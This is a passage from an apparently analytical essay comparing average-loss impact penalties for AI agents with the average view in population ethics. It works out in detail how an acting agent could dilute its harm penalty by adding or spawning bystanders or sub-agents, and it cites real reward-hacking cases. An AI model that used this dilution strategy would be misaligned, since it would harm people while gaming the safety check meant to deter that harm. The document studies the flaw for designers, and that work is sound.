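On the debit view, even the best realistic life leaves a small debit, because nobody satisfies every desire. Singer acknowledges that this implies it would have been better if none of us had been born. He resists that conclusion because he thinks a universe full of people leading rich lives is obviously better than one without any sentient life. To account for this, he adds a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, but he admits that it isn't easy to say what to do when the two kinds conflict.

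Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, gives reasons to think that new satisfied desires benefit people. Introducing a friend to a dish or hobby that they come to love seems kind. If giving someone a frustrated desire harms them, that is some reason to think that giving them a satisfied one benefits them. And death seems bad for a newborn baby, or for a teenager who has never thought about the future, although neither has desires about the years they would miss.

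McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, rejects the debit view as a general account of desires. He argues that people start life with no desires, so if acquiring and satisfying desires only returned them to neutral, nobody would have a life worth living on a view that measures well-being by preferences. He accepts the debit view for desires that matter only on condition that one is going to stay alive, as he says thirst often does. Other desires give people a reason to go on living, and satisfying those is a positive good. A robot that wants a charged battery merely to keep running looks more like the thirsty person. But an easily satisfied agent could also have desires of the more valuable kind, so the argument gives no grounds for dismissing all such newcomers.

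Dietz considers a compromise on which a new desire doesn't count from the perspective of whoever is deciding whether to create it, but does count from other people's perspectives, and from the creator's once it exists. Hypnotising a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland* would not benefit her, but buying her the book afterwards would. Dietz thinks the proposal has serious drawbacks, since how well a person's life is going would depend on who was judging it and when. A penalty that followed this rule would disregard new agents at the step that creates them, so they could not erase a harm done in the same step. From the next step on, they would count like everyone else and dilute any harm that followed.

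### Whether that good can cancel a harm

*Minimalist Axiologies* (Ajantaival, 2024) opens with the question of whether creating other things can counterbalance suffering. An old argument for eating meat assumes that something similar is possible. Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without it there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the replaceability argument, which holds that the next animal's life makes up for the loss to the one that dies.

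Summing everyone's value gives Stephen's answer with fewer newcomers than averaging does. The shortcut lowers the original bystanders' total from 600 to 500, so one newcomer with a value of 100 restores the sum to 600, whereas averaging required three.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked Singer why, if the preferences of others can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire cannot also outweigh it. Singer replied with the debit view, which holds that a new preference creates a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit, so new preferences cannot outweigh a loss. McMahan thinks this reply fails, and notes that Singer has since adopted a utilitarianism based on pleasure. But McMahan agrees that creating a person does not normally make up for killing another. In his view, the reason to satisfy an existing interest is stronger than the reason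 to produce the same benefit by bringing someone new into existence.

Enough weaker reasons can still outweigh a stronger one, and McMahan concedes that enough happy newcomers would do so. He therefore adds constraints against harming and killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. These constraints hold even when breaking them would produce more good overall, except perhaps in extreme conditions. Anyone who rejects such constraints must accept that some number of newcomers would outweigh the stronger reason.

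A designer can see a problem with using the newcomers' good to reduce a harm penalty without settling that dispute. Even if it is excellent that three contented agents exist, the designer can still record that two people lost 50 each, just as a firm that hires three people still owes damages to the two it injured. If creating contented agents deserves a reward, the designer can put that reward in a separate term with its own weight, so that it is clear how much harm the reward is allowed to offset.

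The newcomers' welfare can't justify the reduction in the average-loss penalty, because adding miserable agents with nothing left to lose lowers the penalty just as much as adding contented ones. Someone who believed that happy newcomers make up for the harm would have no reason to accept the same reduction for miserable ones.

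## The same problem in the average view of population ethics

Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has a theory with the same structure as the average-loss penalty. The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, and the total view ranks them by their summed welfare. For *n* people whose lifetime welfare is *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, the two values are

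$$V_{\text{total}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i,\qquad V_{\text{average}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i .$$

These numbers need a zero point, which *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) sets at a neutral life, one with the same welfare as a life with nothing good or bad in it. Better lives have positive welfare and worse ones have negative welfare.

The total and average views always agree about populations of equal size, because dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change which is larger. They can disagree when the sizes differ, and much of the average view's appeal comes from one such disagreement. Parfit pointed out that on the total view, however good the lives in a population are, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000, while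 1,001 people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,001. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids it by ranking the smaller population higher, since its average is 100 and the larger population's is 1.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) describes the average view as often discussed but rarely endorsed.

### Objections to the average view

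Parfit imagined a hell in which sadistic tyrants make almost everyone's life much worse than nothing. The tyrants truthfully promise that if people have children, the children will suffer slightly less than their parents. Suppose ten people have a welfare of −100 and they have ten children at −90. The average rises from −100 to −95, so on the average view the ten people ought to have the children. Parfit called this absurd. His objection assumes that the children's lives are worse than no life at all and that their birth benefits nobody else, so adding them cannot make the world better.

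Arrhenius calls the general form of this judgement the Negative Mere Addition Principle and considers it uncontroversial. The total view satisfies it, since the total in the example falls from −1,000 to −1,900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives an extreme case in which the average view violates it. The average view implies that a world with only one person, who is constantly tortured, is worse than a world with millions of people whose lives are each just slightly less bad.

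Another objection to the average view is that it implies adding happy people can make the world worse. If ten people are at 60 and ten more are added at 50 without affecting them, the average drops to 55. But the newcomers would have good lives and nobody would be worse off, so it seems that adding them could not make the world worse. The average view also implies that a population of very good lives is worse than a single person who is slightly better off.

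Arrhenius combined good and bad additions in what he named the Sadistic Conclusion. A view implies it if adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, when neither addition affects those who already exist. In his example, one person has a welfare of 100, and the choice is between adding two people at +1 and adding one person at −1. The averages are 34 and 49.5, so the average view favors the unhappy life. (Arrhenius was actually criticising a compromise between the average and total views by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which gives values of about 92 and 94.)

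On the average view, adding a few terrible lives can be better than adding many happy ones, even if the happy lives are nearly as good as the existing ones. In a world of a thousand people with a welfare of 100, adding another thousand at 98 lowers the average to 99. Adding five people at −100 instead lowers it only to about 99.005.

A more general objection starts from the idea that which option is better should not depend on the welfare of people who will exist whatever one chooses and whom the choice does not affect. Tarsney and Thomas call a view separable if it meets this condition. The average view, unlike the total view, is not separable.

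Suppose we can create either one person with welfare 30 or four people with welfare 20 each, in a world that already contains ten others. If those ten are at 0, the averages are 2.7 and 5.7, so creating four people is better on the average view. If they are at 60, the averages are 57.3 and 48.6, so creating one is better. The ten are equally well off under either option, yet their welfare determines which option is better.

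### From welfare to loss

To compare the average view with the average-loss penalty, let each bystander's welfare be minus its loss:

$$w_i=-\ell_i$$

Someone who loses 50 then has a welfare of −50, and an unaffected agent has a welfare of 0. The penalty is −λ times average welfare, so an acting agent that minimises the penalty maximises average welfare in a world where nobody can rise above zero. The comparisons below are calculated from this substitution and do not come from the philosophical literature.

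Zero used to mark a neutral life, but on the new scale it marks any life that the action made no worse, whether wonderful or dreadful.

Parfit's objection applies in full to the averaged penalty. The ninety newcomers who lost 9 each in the earlier example correspond to the children in hell. The action harms all of them and their presence helps nobody, yet adding them lowers the penalty to 9.1 because they lose less than the average of 10. The torture case also has a counterpart. With λ = 1, an action that takes 60 from the only bystander incurs a penalty of 60, while an action that takes 59 from each of a million bystanders incurs a penalty of 59.

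The objection about happy lives does not apply here, since nobody on this scale has positive welfare. The nearest case is adding an unaffected agent, whose welfare is zero. If the action harms anyone, adding this agent lowers the average loss and so counts as an improvement. If the action harms nobody, the average loss stays at zero and the addition makes no difference.

On the average view, adding a person with a neutral life is an improvement only when average welfare is already below zero. If ten people each have a welfare of 60, adding such a person lowers the average to 54.5, which makes the outcome worse on this view. The penalty instead averages losses, which cannot be negative, so adding an unaffected agent, whose loss is zero, never raises the penalty and lowers it whenever anyone has been harmed.

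The Sadistic Conclusion does not carry over in its strict form, because Arrhenius's formal definition requires a group of people with positive welfare to compare with the unhappy ones, and no one has positive welfare on the loss scale. Tarsney and Thomas likewise say that a related conclusion is trivially false if positive welfare is impossible.

A weaker relative does survive if unaffected agents take the place of happy people. Suppose *n* bystanders have an average loss of L̄, and the choice is between adding *k* unaffected agents and adding *m* agents who lose ℓ each. Comparing the two new averages shows that the harmed newcomers lower the penalty more if

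$$m\,\ell\,(n+k)<n\bar L\,(m-k).$$

The ten bystanders have a total loss of 100, an average of 10. Adding one unaffected person lowers the average to 9.1, while adding ninety people who lose 1 each lowers it to 1.9. The penalty is therefore lower for the addition that harms ninety more people. This can happen only when the harmed newcomers outnumber the unaffected ones, because the right-hand side is positive only if *m* is greater than *k*. In Arrhenius's cases, by contrast, the average view can favor adding a few bad lives over adding many good ones.

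For this reason, the penalty passes a test that the average view fails. The Weak Non-Sadism Condition in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) requires only that there be some number of lives at some negative welfare level such that adding them is never better than adding lives with positive welfare, however many. The average view fails because any given number of terrible lives hardly lowers the average of a large enough happy population, whereas enough lives just above zero lower it almost to zero. If "positive" is replaced with "unaffected", the penalty passes, because adding a single harmed newcomer never lowers it more than adding one or more unaffected newcomers would.

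The separability objection applies differently to the AI penalty than to the average view. If two actions leave the same set of bystanders, the unaffected ones cannot change which action has the higher average loss. But they can change which action the agent chooses, because the agent weighs that loss against a task reward that isn't divided by the number of bystanders. With ten bystanders and λ = 1, the shortcut had a net result of −5. Adding ninety unaffected agents raises the result to +4, even if they would have been present whatever the agent did. In the average view, all value is inside the average, so there is no separate quantity to weigh it against.

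### What a large background population does

Tarsney and Thomas studied how the average view behaves when most of those who exist are out of reach of the decision. They call these the background population, which might include past generations, wild animals and distant aliens. Their results connect the average view to a critical-level view, which is the total view with a constant *c* subtracted from each person's welfare:

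$$V_c(X)=\sum_{i\in X}(w_i-c)$$

Adding a person improves the world if their welfare is above *c* and worsens it if their welfare is below *c*. When *c* is 0, this is the total view.

By their Theorem 1, the average view's rankings approach those of a critical-level view as the background population grows, with *c* equal to the background's average welfare. The proof is short. Let *X* be the people who exist under one option, |*X*| their number and X̄ their average, and let *Z* be the background, with average *c*. Subtracting *c* from the average of everyone together gives

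$$\frac{|X|\bar X+|Z|c}{|X|+|Z|}-c=\frac{|X|(\bar X-c)}{|X|+|Z|}=\frac{V_c(X)}{|X|+|Z|}.$$

For another option *Y*, the result is *V*_c(*Y*)/(|*Y*| + |*Z*|). If the background is vastly larger than both *X* and *Y*, the two denominators are almost equal, so the option with the larger numerator also has the higher average. The theorem gives an exact threshold too. If the critical-level view ranks *X* above *Y*, the average view is certain to agree once

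$$|Z|>\frac{|X|\,V_c(Y)-|Y|\,V_c(X)}{V_c(X)-V_c(Y)}.$$

The background population needed can be modest. In an example adapted from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have a welfare of 1. They could all rise to 2, or a hundred billion new people could be added at 1.5. The table gives the overall average for different numbers of background beings at welfare 0.

| Background at 0 | Existing people rise to 2 | New people at 1.5 |
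|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 4 billion | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 5 billion | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 100 billion | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Without a background population, the average view favors helping the existing people, however many new people would be created. With a background population above about 4.3 billion, it agrees with the total view that creating the new people is better. If the background population's average welfare were 2, each new life would instead count as −0.5, and the average view would again favor helping the existing people.

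The theorem undercuts the main attraction of the average view. If a large background population has welfare 0, adding an enormous number of lives barely worth living can be better than adding any given group of excellent ones. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition. If the large background population has positive welfare, adding people with positive welfare can be worse than adding people who all have negative welfare. They point out that the average view implies both results, whereas an additive view, which sums a separate value for each person, implies only one of the corresponding conclusions.

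They are mainly interested in human extinction. Under one set of assumptions, they calculate how much average welfare the present generation should give up per unit of reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that prevents 10¹⁷ future lives. On the average view, the answer for the same catastrophe is about 2 with no background population and about 20 million with a background population of 10²⁰ beings at welfare 0.

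In the average-loss penalty, the unaffected agents are the background, and each loses exactly zero, so *c* is 0. As their number grows, the penalty's ranking of outcomes gets closer to the ranking by total loss. This helps with Parfit's objection. Without unaffected agents, the penalty is lower for taking 59 from each of a million bystanders than for taking 60 from one. Adding one unaffected agent to each case changes the penalties to about 59 and 30, so the smaller harm gets the smaller penalty.

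The theorem does not solve dilution, because it concerns only the order of outcomes and the relative sizes of the differences between them. The absolute differences still shrink towards zero as |*Z*| grows, since |*Z*| is in the denominator. This does not matter in a theory that only compares outcomes with one another, but the acting agent compares the penalty with a task reward that stays the same size.

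The theorem also does not cover ties. Tarsney and Thomas note that if the critical-level view ranks two outcomes as equal, convergence implies nothing about how the average view ranks them. Adding an unaffected agent produces such a tie because it leaves the total loss unchanged, but it still lowers the average loss.

### Steering averagists from another galaxy

The average view's rankings depend on the background population, so anyone who controls that population can influence people who hold the view. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in the Andromeda Galaxy accepts the total view. The galaxies can affect each other only by exchanging messages. To get the Milky Way to maximise total welfare, the Andromedans breed an astronomical number of small, short-lived animals whose experiences are mostly bland, and send proof that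 the animals exist. The averagists now have to count a vast background population with welfare near zero, so by Theorem 1 they act almost as if they accepted the total view.

In the example of the ten billion people, five billion such animals would be enough to make the averagists create the hundred billion newcomers. The Andromedans would also have made the world worse by the averagists' own standard, because the animals would have lowered the overall average from 1 to 0.67 even before the averagists acted. Tarsney and Thomas therefore call the average view potentially self-defeating, since the existence of people who follow it gives others an incentive to do what it ranks as bad. An additive view cannot be exploited in this way.

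Tarsney and Thomas (2020) note in an earlier version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the scheme might be efficient if creating bland creatures and proving they exist takes few resources. But if the universe already contains a huge background population, the Andromedans may be unable to shift its average welfare much.

The Andromedans are a third party who steer somebody else's decisions, whereas an acting agent that dilutes its penalty changes the terms of its own decision. It needs no messages or proof to do this, only more agents in the count. While average welfare in the Milky Way is positive, the averagists have a reason to object to the bland animals and would not create them themselves. The acting agent has no such reason to object to unaffected agents. Nobody is above zero on the loss scale, so adding them raises the average whenever the action does any harm.

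A rival firm that wanted the agent to take the shortcut could also send ninety unaffected agents into the environment, and the acting agent would respond as if it had created them itself. Counting a large existing population gives a designer little useful protection against this. If the count already includes a billion unaffected agents, a few more will hardly change the penalty, but only because the penalty is already close to zero.

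### How defenders of the average view reply

Tarsney and Thomas name the economist John Harsanyi among the few defenders of the average view, and the best-known argument for it is his. He argued that an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each person should choose the world with the highest average welfare. *Reframing Average Utilitarianism*, an online forum post, applies this idea to populations of different sizes. World A has a million people with welfare 10, and world B has a hundred people with welfare 11. The total view favors A by a wide margin, but anyone about to become a random citizen of one of these worlds would choose B.

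A critic can reply that this argument assumes the observer is certain to exist in either world. If the observer could instead be anyone in a fixed pool of possible people, most of whom never come to exist, they are ten thousand times more likely to exist in A. If nonexistence counts as 0, A is then the better choice, and the argument supports the total view.

Even if the observer is guaranteed to exist, the argument gives limited support to dividing a penalty by the number of bystanders, including newcomers. Adding newcomers makes an observer who might be anyone in the group less likely to be one of the two whom the shortcut harms, but it doesn't reduce the danger to an observer who knows they are one of the original ten.

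Another defence of the average view is that competing theories are no better. Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) begins by observing that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications. Arrhenius's work supports this. In 2000 he proved that no theory based only on welfare can satisfy three plausible conditions and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and a preference for some unequal populations over equal ones with higher average welfare. His 2011 theorem gives a similar result from weaker conditions.

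The total view has problems beyond the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius shows that, on this view, a population of excellent lives can be worse than one made up of terrible lives and a great many lives barely worth living. For example, ten people with welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000, while ten people at −100 and 2,001 people at 1 have a total of 1,001.

This defence is much weaker for a penalty. The Repugnant Conclusion and the worse case that Arrhenius describes both require people with positive welfare, but a penalty on total loss counts only losses. A designer who uses one doesn't have to accept that enough slightly happy lives can compensate for terrible harms. Many tiny losses can still add up to more than a few enormous ones, which some people would find hard to accept, but the same is true of an average over a fixed number of bystanders.

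Averagists can also reject the principles behind the objections. One principle is that adding happy people can never make a world worse. Several philosophers who do not hold the average view reject it, and Arrhenius reports that Parfit doubted it for cases where the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else. Arrhenius also cites one philosopher, Erik Carlson, who questions whether the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable. But these replies do not answer the objection from Parfit's hell, which is the one that applies in full to the penalty, because it is far harder to deny that adding miserable lives makes a world worse.

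An averagist might reduce the background population by excluding the dead and averaging over future people only. Tarsney and Thomas accept that such versions of the view challenge their argument. In their 2020 version they add that even among people alive now or soon to be born, most are effectively background in most choices, because any one decision affects so few of them. In the case of the Andromedans, they do not think exploitability is a weighty reason to reject the average view, since almost every agent can be exploited in some way.

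### Where the parallel ends

The average view is a theory of what makes one outcome better than another, so a convincing counterexample counts against it even if nothing like it will ever happen. A penalty is used to train an agent or guide its planning, so it has to work only in situations the agent will meet or can bring about. If the number of bystanders is fixed, Parfit's hell is a problem for the average view but not for the penalty's designer.

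If the number of bystanders can change, the designer is in a worse position than the philosopher. Averagists who learned what the Andromedans were doing could reject their theory or ignore its advice in that case. An agent that maximises its task reward minus the penalty has no other reason to avoid harm, so if it finds a way to lower the penalty during training or planning, its choice will reflect the lower penalty even if the harm is the same.

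A designer can also use a formula without believing that it describes what is good. A designer who accepts the total view might average losses so that one penalty weight works in buildings of different sizes, and one who accepts the average view might penalise total loss because it is harder to manipulate. The choice depends on how the agent will behave under each penalty, and a designer can't work that out from arguments about the value of populations.

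Even a designer who accepts the average view could reject the average-loss penalty. Suppose the acting agent creates ninety bystanders with neutral lives, each with an actual welfare of 0, and then takes the shortcut. Average welfare falls from 60 to 5, which an averagist would regard as a disaster. But if creating the newcomers doesn't count as a loss, the average-loss penalty for the shortcut falls from 10 to 1.

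## When adding agents pays for the acting agent

Adding ninety agents to an environment takes time or computing power, so an acting agent doesn't always gain by diluting its penalty. The rules below for when it gains, like the dilution formula, come from arithmetic, not published results.

Suppose the shortcut is worth 15 to the acting agent, instead of 5 as in the earlier examples. The agent then takes it even at the full penalty of 10, and only has to decide whether to add other agents.

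### Five conditions

Adding agents can lower the acting agent's penalty only if all of these hold:

1. The designer divides by the number of bystanders present, and that number changes when somebody arrives.
2. Newcomers count as bystanders, and each loses less than the current average.
3. The acting agent can create or admit them.
4. Some harm, or some risk of harm, remains on the plan that the agent prefers.
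5. The agent's planning or learning reaches actions that add agents.

If the designer had fixed the divisor at 10, ninety unaffected newcomers would leave the penalty at 10, and newcomers who lost something would raise it. The rewards that Alamdari and colleagues proposed in 2021 have the same protection if the designer sets the probabilities P(*V*) before training. But one way they mention of getting those probabilities is to observe the environment. If a system kept updating its estimate while the acting agent worked, and weighted each value function by how often it observed agents of that kind, a crowd of newcomers would reduce the weight given to the people already there, even without an explicit division by *n* in the code.

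The penalty stays at 10 however many newcomers arrive if the average excludes them, or if it includes them and each loses 10. If it includes ninety newcomers who each lose 20, the penalty rises to 19.

The standard models of multi-agent reinforcement learning fix the number of agents before training, so an agent cannot create or admit others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train systems in which one language model directs others, extends the standard model with actions that start and end sub-agents, and includes the current number of agents in the state. One of its examples is the model in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), which splits a task into sub-problems and works on them concurrently. Its orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, can start up to 100 sub-agents and learns in training how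 many to use. An acting agent without such actions may still benefit when unaffected agents arrive, but it cannot choose to add them.

An agent that takes the ordinary route harms nobody, so its penalty is zero with or without newcomers, and adding them would waste effort. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or never tries opening the gate while it learns, won't discover how newcomers affect its penalty.

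### The first newcomer and the best group size

Let *H* be the bystanders' total loss, *n* their number and *c* the cost of each newcomer, in the same units as the task reward. One unaffected newcomer lowers the penalty from λ*H*/*n* to λ*H*/(*n* + 1). It pays for itself if the saving is greater than its cost:

$$\frac{\lambda H}{n}-\frac{\lambda H}{n+1}=\frac{\lambda H}{n(n+1)}>c$$

With λ = 1, *H* = 100 and *n* = 10, adding the first unaffected agent reduces the penalty by 100/110, or about 0.91. If adding it lowers the acting agent's reward by 0.01, the reduction in penalty is about ninety times that loss.

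Later newcomers save less. If the group grows to *N* in all, the acting agent pays

$$\frac{\lambda H}{N}+c\,(N-n).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best group size:

$$N^{*}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\lambda H}{c}}$$

In the example this is √(100/0.01) = 100, so the agent adds ninety newcomers. The ninetieth lowers the penalty by 0.0101, slightly more than the 0.01 the agent loses by adding it. The ninety-first would lower the penalty by only 0.0099.

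| Newcomers | Penalty | Cost of newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.09 | 0.01 | 9.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 5.10 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 190 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 2.40 |

The agent doesn't have to get the number exactly right. Anywhere between 40 and 190 newcomers, it pays no more than 2.40.

The best group size, *N*\*, doesn't depend on the initial number of bystanders, as long as that number is below *N*\*. If it is above *N*\*, the agent adds nobody. The best size grows with the square root of the penalty weight λ, so a designer who quadruples λ to make the agent more careful also doubles the best size, from 100 to 200. If adding newcomers has no downside for the agent, there is no best size, and the agent gains from every newcomer it can add.

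The same rule applies to risk, with the expected loss in place of *H*. Suppose the ordinary route carries a 2% chance of an accident in which the ten bystanders lose a total of 100. The expected loss is 2, and adding the first newcomer lowers the expected penalty by 0.018, so even an agent that doesn't intend to harm anyone would add four newcomers.

### Newcomers who are harmed too

If the action also costs each of the *m* newcomers ℓ, the average loss is

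$$\frac{H+m\ell}{n+m}=\ell+\frac{H-n\ell}{n+m}.$$

The newcomers can't bring the average below ℓ, but they still shrink the rest. Both rules therefore carry over with *H* − *n*ℓ in place of *H*. The best group size becomes

$$N^{*}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\,(H-n\ell)}{c}}.$$

If each newcomer loses 1, this is √(90/0.01), or about 95, so the agent adds 85. The total loss nearly doubles, from 100 to 185, but the average falls to 1.95. Including the 0.85 for adding the newcomers, the agent's penalty is 2.8, less than a third of what it would have been without them.

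| Loss per newcomer | Newcomers added | Total loss | Penalty plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 85 | 185 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 61 | 405 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 22 | 298 | 9.5 |

When newcomers lose 9 each, the agent almost triples the total loss to save itself less than 0.5. With the other values unchanged, it would keep adding them unless each lost about 9.9 or more.

If adding either kind of newcomer took the same effort, the agent would always choose those who lose nothing. But keeping people out of harm's way can take more effort. Suppose that, before the penalty, adding an unaffected newcomer lowers the agent's score by 0.05, because the agent has to find it a safe place to stand, and adding one who loses 1 lowers it by 0.01. With only unaffected newcomers, the agent does best by adding 35, which lowers its score by about 4 in total, including the penalty. With harmed newcomers,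 the total is 2.8, so the agent would leave them in harm's way.

### Small groups are the most exposed

The saving from the first newcomer has *n*(*n* + 1) in the denominator, so for a given total loss it falls roughly with the square of the group's size. In the table, the total loss is fixed at 100 and the cost at 0.01.

| Original bystanders | Penalty without newcomers | Saved by the first newcomer | Best number to add | Penalty plus cost |
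|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 16.7 | 98 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 90 | 1.90 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.039 | 50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.10 |

The top row covers a household robot with two residents to consider. If it harms both, one unaffected visitor lowers its penalty by a third. A robot in an office of a hundred people would have no reason to bring anyone in, but its penalty for the same harm is already only 1.

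Large groups are more vulnerable to dilution if the total harm grows with group size. When the average loss stays at 10, the first newcomer lowers it by 10/(*n* + 1), which is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size rather than to its square. In an office of a hundred people who lose 1,000 in total, the first newcomer lowers the average loss by 0.099, and the agent would add about 216 people. It would add no one only if the group already had about a thousand people or more.

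### Finding the strategy by trial and error

Each newcomer up to the ninetieth leaves the acting agent slightly better off, so the agent doesn't have to foresee the whole strategy. If the first newcomer happened to wander in through an open gate during training, the penalty would fall by 0.91, and the learning algorithm would make opening the gate slightly more likely. Early newcomers are the easiest to learn from because they lower the penalty most. The second lowers it by 0.76 and the tenth by 0.26.

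The strategy would be harder to find if opening the gate added a fixed 2 to the agent's total. The total would then be 11.1 with one newcomer and 10.4 with two, both worse than the original 10, and would fall below 10 only with three or more. A learner that changes its behaviour in small steps might never get that far, but a planner that compares whole plans would find that ninety newcomers bring the total down to 3.9.

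No experiment appears to have tested whether an agent will add bystanders to lower its penalty, but trained agents have lowered a penalty by removing things from their environment, without being told to. Some boards in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark based on the Game of Life, contain yellow patterns that develop at random. Training with an impact penalty made agents less safe towards these patterns, because destroying newly generated ones brought the board closer to its initial state and so lowered the penalty.

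Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, sometimes exploited the chance to change its own inputs. Their mitigation strategy stopped this. Alamdari and colleagues also trained their agents with Q-learning.

Evidence from systems that can start other agents is mixed. Kimi's account of training K2.5 says the orchestrator tended to do everything with a single agent. The developers added a reward for starting sub-agents, then another for completed subtasks to guard against "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing up the task. So an orchestrator can learn to add agents just to increase its reward, but this one had to be encouraged to start them at all, with a reward given directly for doing so. An average-loss penalty rewards adding agents only when there is harm, and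 only by increasing the divisor, which gives a learner a weaker signal.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes two further obstacles. A system generally has to try both starting and not starting a sub-agent in comparable situations to learn what starting one contributes. It is also hard to tell what any one decision contributed when a single reward arrives at the end of a long run. If the penalty is applied only at the end, dilution could therefore take longer to learn, although it is then easier to carry out.

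### When the count takes place

All but one of the 2021 rewards assess the effect on others only in the terminal state. Alamdari and colleagues call this two-stage setting a reasonable approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are away. If such a robot's penalty averaged over whoever was present at the end, the robot could do its damage and then let in ninety unaffected newcomers just before it finished. The newcomers could leave as soon as the penalty had been calculated.

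For agents that act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues propose a reward that takes account of others at every step. In their example, an agent carries a tool for its whole shift, long after it stops needing it, while others wait. Measuring harm only at the end would miss this if the tool were back in its place by then.

Applying the penalty at every step makes dilution less worthwhile if keeping newcomers lowers the agent's reward. Suppose each newcomer lowers it by 0.01 for every step it stays. If the penalty applies once, at the end, ninety newcomers need to stay for only one step, which lowers the reward by 0.9. Suppose instead that the designer spreads the same penalty over the fifty steps after the harm, with λ = 0.02 at each step. The first newcomer then reduces the penalty by only 0.018 per step, and the best group size for the agent falls to √(2/0.01), or about 14. The agent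 adds four newcomers and loses about 9.1 over the fifty steps, counting both the penalty and the reward lost by keeping them, compared with 10 if it adds none.

If the agent loses 0.01 for each newcomer it creates and nothing for keeping them, spreading the penalty makes no difference. The agent creates ninety newcomers before the harm begins, keeps them for all fifty steps and still loses 1.9.

How long newcomers have to stay also depends on the baseline. If a penalty is applied at every step, like that of Krakovna and colleagues, and the baseline is the initial state, a lasting harm counts at each step, so newcomers have to stay for as long as it lasts. If the penalty instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, the harm may count only at the step that causes it. Newcomers then have to arrive before the harm, but they can leave after one step.

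The 2020 approach based on future tasks is in between. As Alamdari and colleagues describe it, the agent receives the auxiliary reward in every state, multiplied by 1 − γ in states before the end. Krakovna and colleagues interpret this factor as the probability that the agent will switch to its next task then. A penalty on bystanders' losses could use the same weights. On average, this would be like counting bystanders at a moment the agent can't predict, so the agent would have to keep newcomers around whenever the count might happen.

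When a penalty is applied only at the end, an agent can also avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, and prove that every optimal policy reaches the end with probability 1 if every step has a negative task reward, there is no discounting and the agent has some way to be sure of finishing. These conditions don't limit how many agents can be present at the end.

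### What it costs to add agents

The reward the agent loses per newcomer, *c*, depends on whether it has to bring them in one at a time. In the gridworlds of Alamdari and colleagues, the acting agent loses 1 for every step. If fetching each newcomer took a step, *c* would be 1, more than the 0.91 by which the first newcomer lowers the penalty, so the agent would fetch nobody. If one step opened a gate to all ninety, the agent would lose 1 for the step and 1 to the penalty, a total of 2.

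Creating people or animals is much harder than opening a gate. Tarsney and Thomas assume that a being takes more resources to create the further its welfare is from zero, which helps explain why their Andromedans would breed animals with bland experiences. Even miserable newcomers can dilute an average-loss penalty, so the agent can create whichever unaffected kind takes the fewest resources. Only high-value newcomers erase an average-value penalty, and they would take many resources to create if they were people. But a high-value program need not take more resources than a low-value one, since the two may differ only by a number in their reward functions.

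Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (September 2026), reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. K2.5's successor, K2.6, can reportedly use up to 300 sub-agents. If the penalty counted agents like these and the shortcut didn't affect them, adding 300 would lower the average loss from 10 to 0.32, and adding 30,000 would lower it to about 0.003.

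These agents are meant to do useful work, which makes accidental dilution more likely. If a sub-agent speeds up the task, the acting agent gains more from it than it takes to run, so *c* is negative and the acting agent would start it regardless of the penalty. Requiring every sub-agent to complete a real subtask, which Kimi rewards, wouldn't prevent this, because a busy agent enlarges the divisor as much as an idle one.

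Electricity and hardware costs also enter *c* only if the designer deducts them from the acting agent's reward. If the operator pays them and the designer doesn't deduct them, adding newcomers doesn't lower the agent's reward, and only the operator's limits stop it from adding more.

An operator could try to spot agents that serve only to enlarge the count, but much of that checking would have to be automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases go to humans.

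If the penalty counts only people, these software agents can't dilute it, and the acting agent would have to let in human visitors instead. Alamdari and colleagues wrote that an agent should consider much more than people, including other acting agents and even "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways". A designer who takes that view and averages over everything present would have to count software agents too, including any that the acting agent starts itself.

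## How dilution weakens the deterrent against harm

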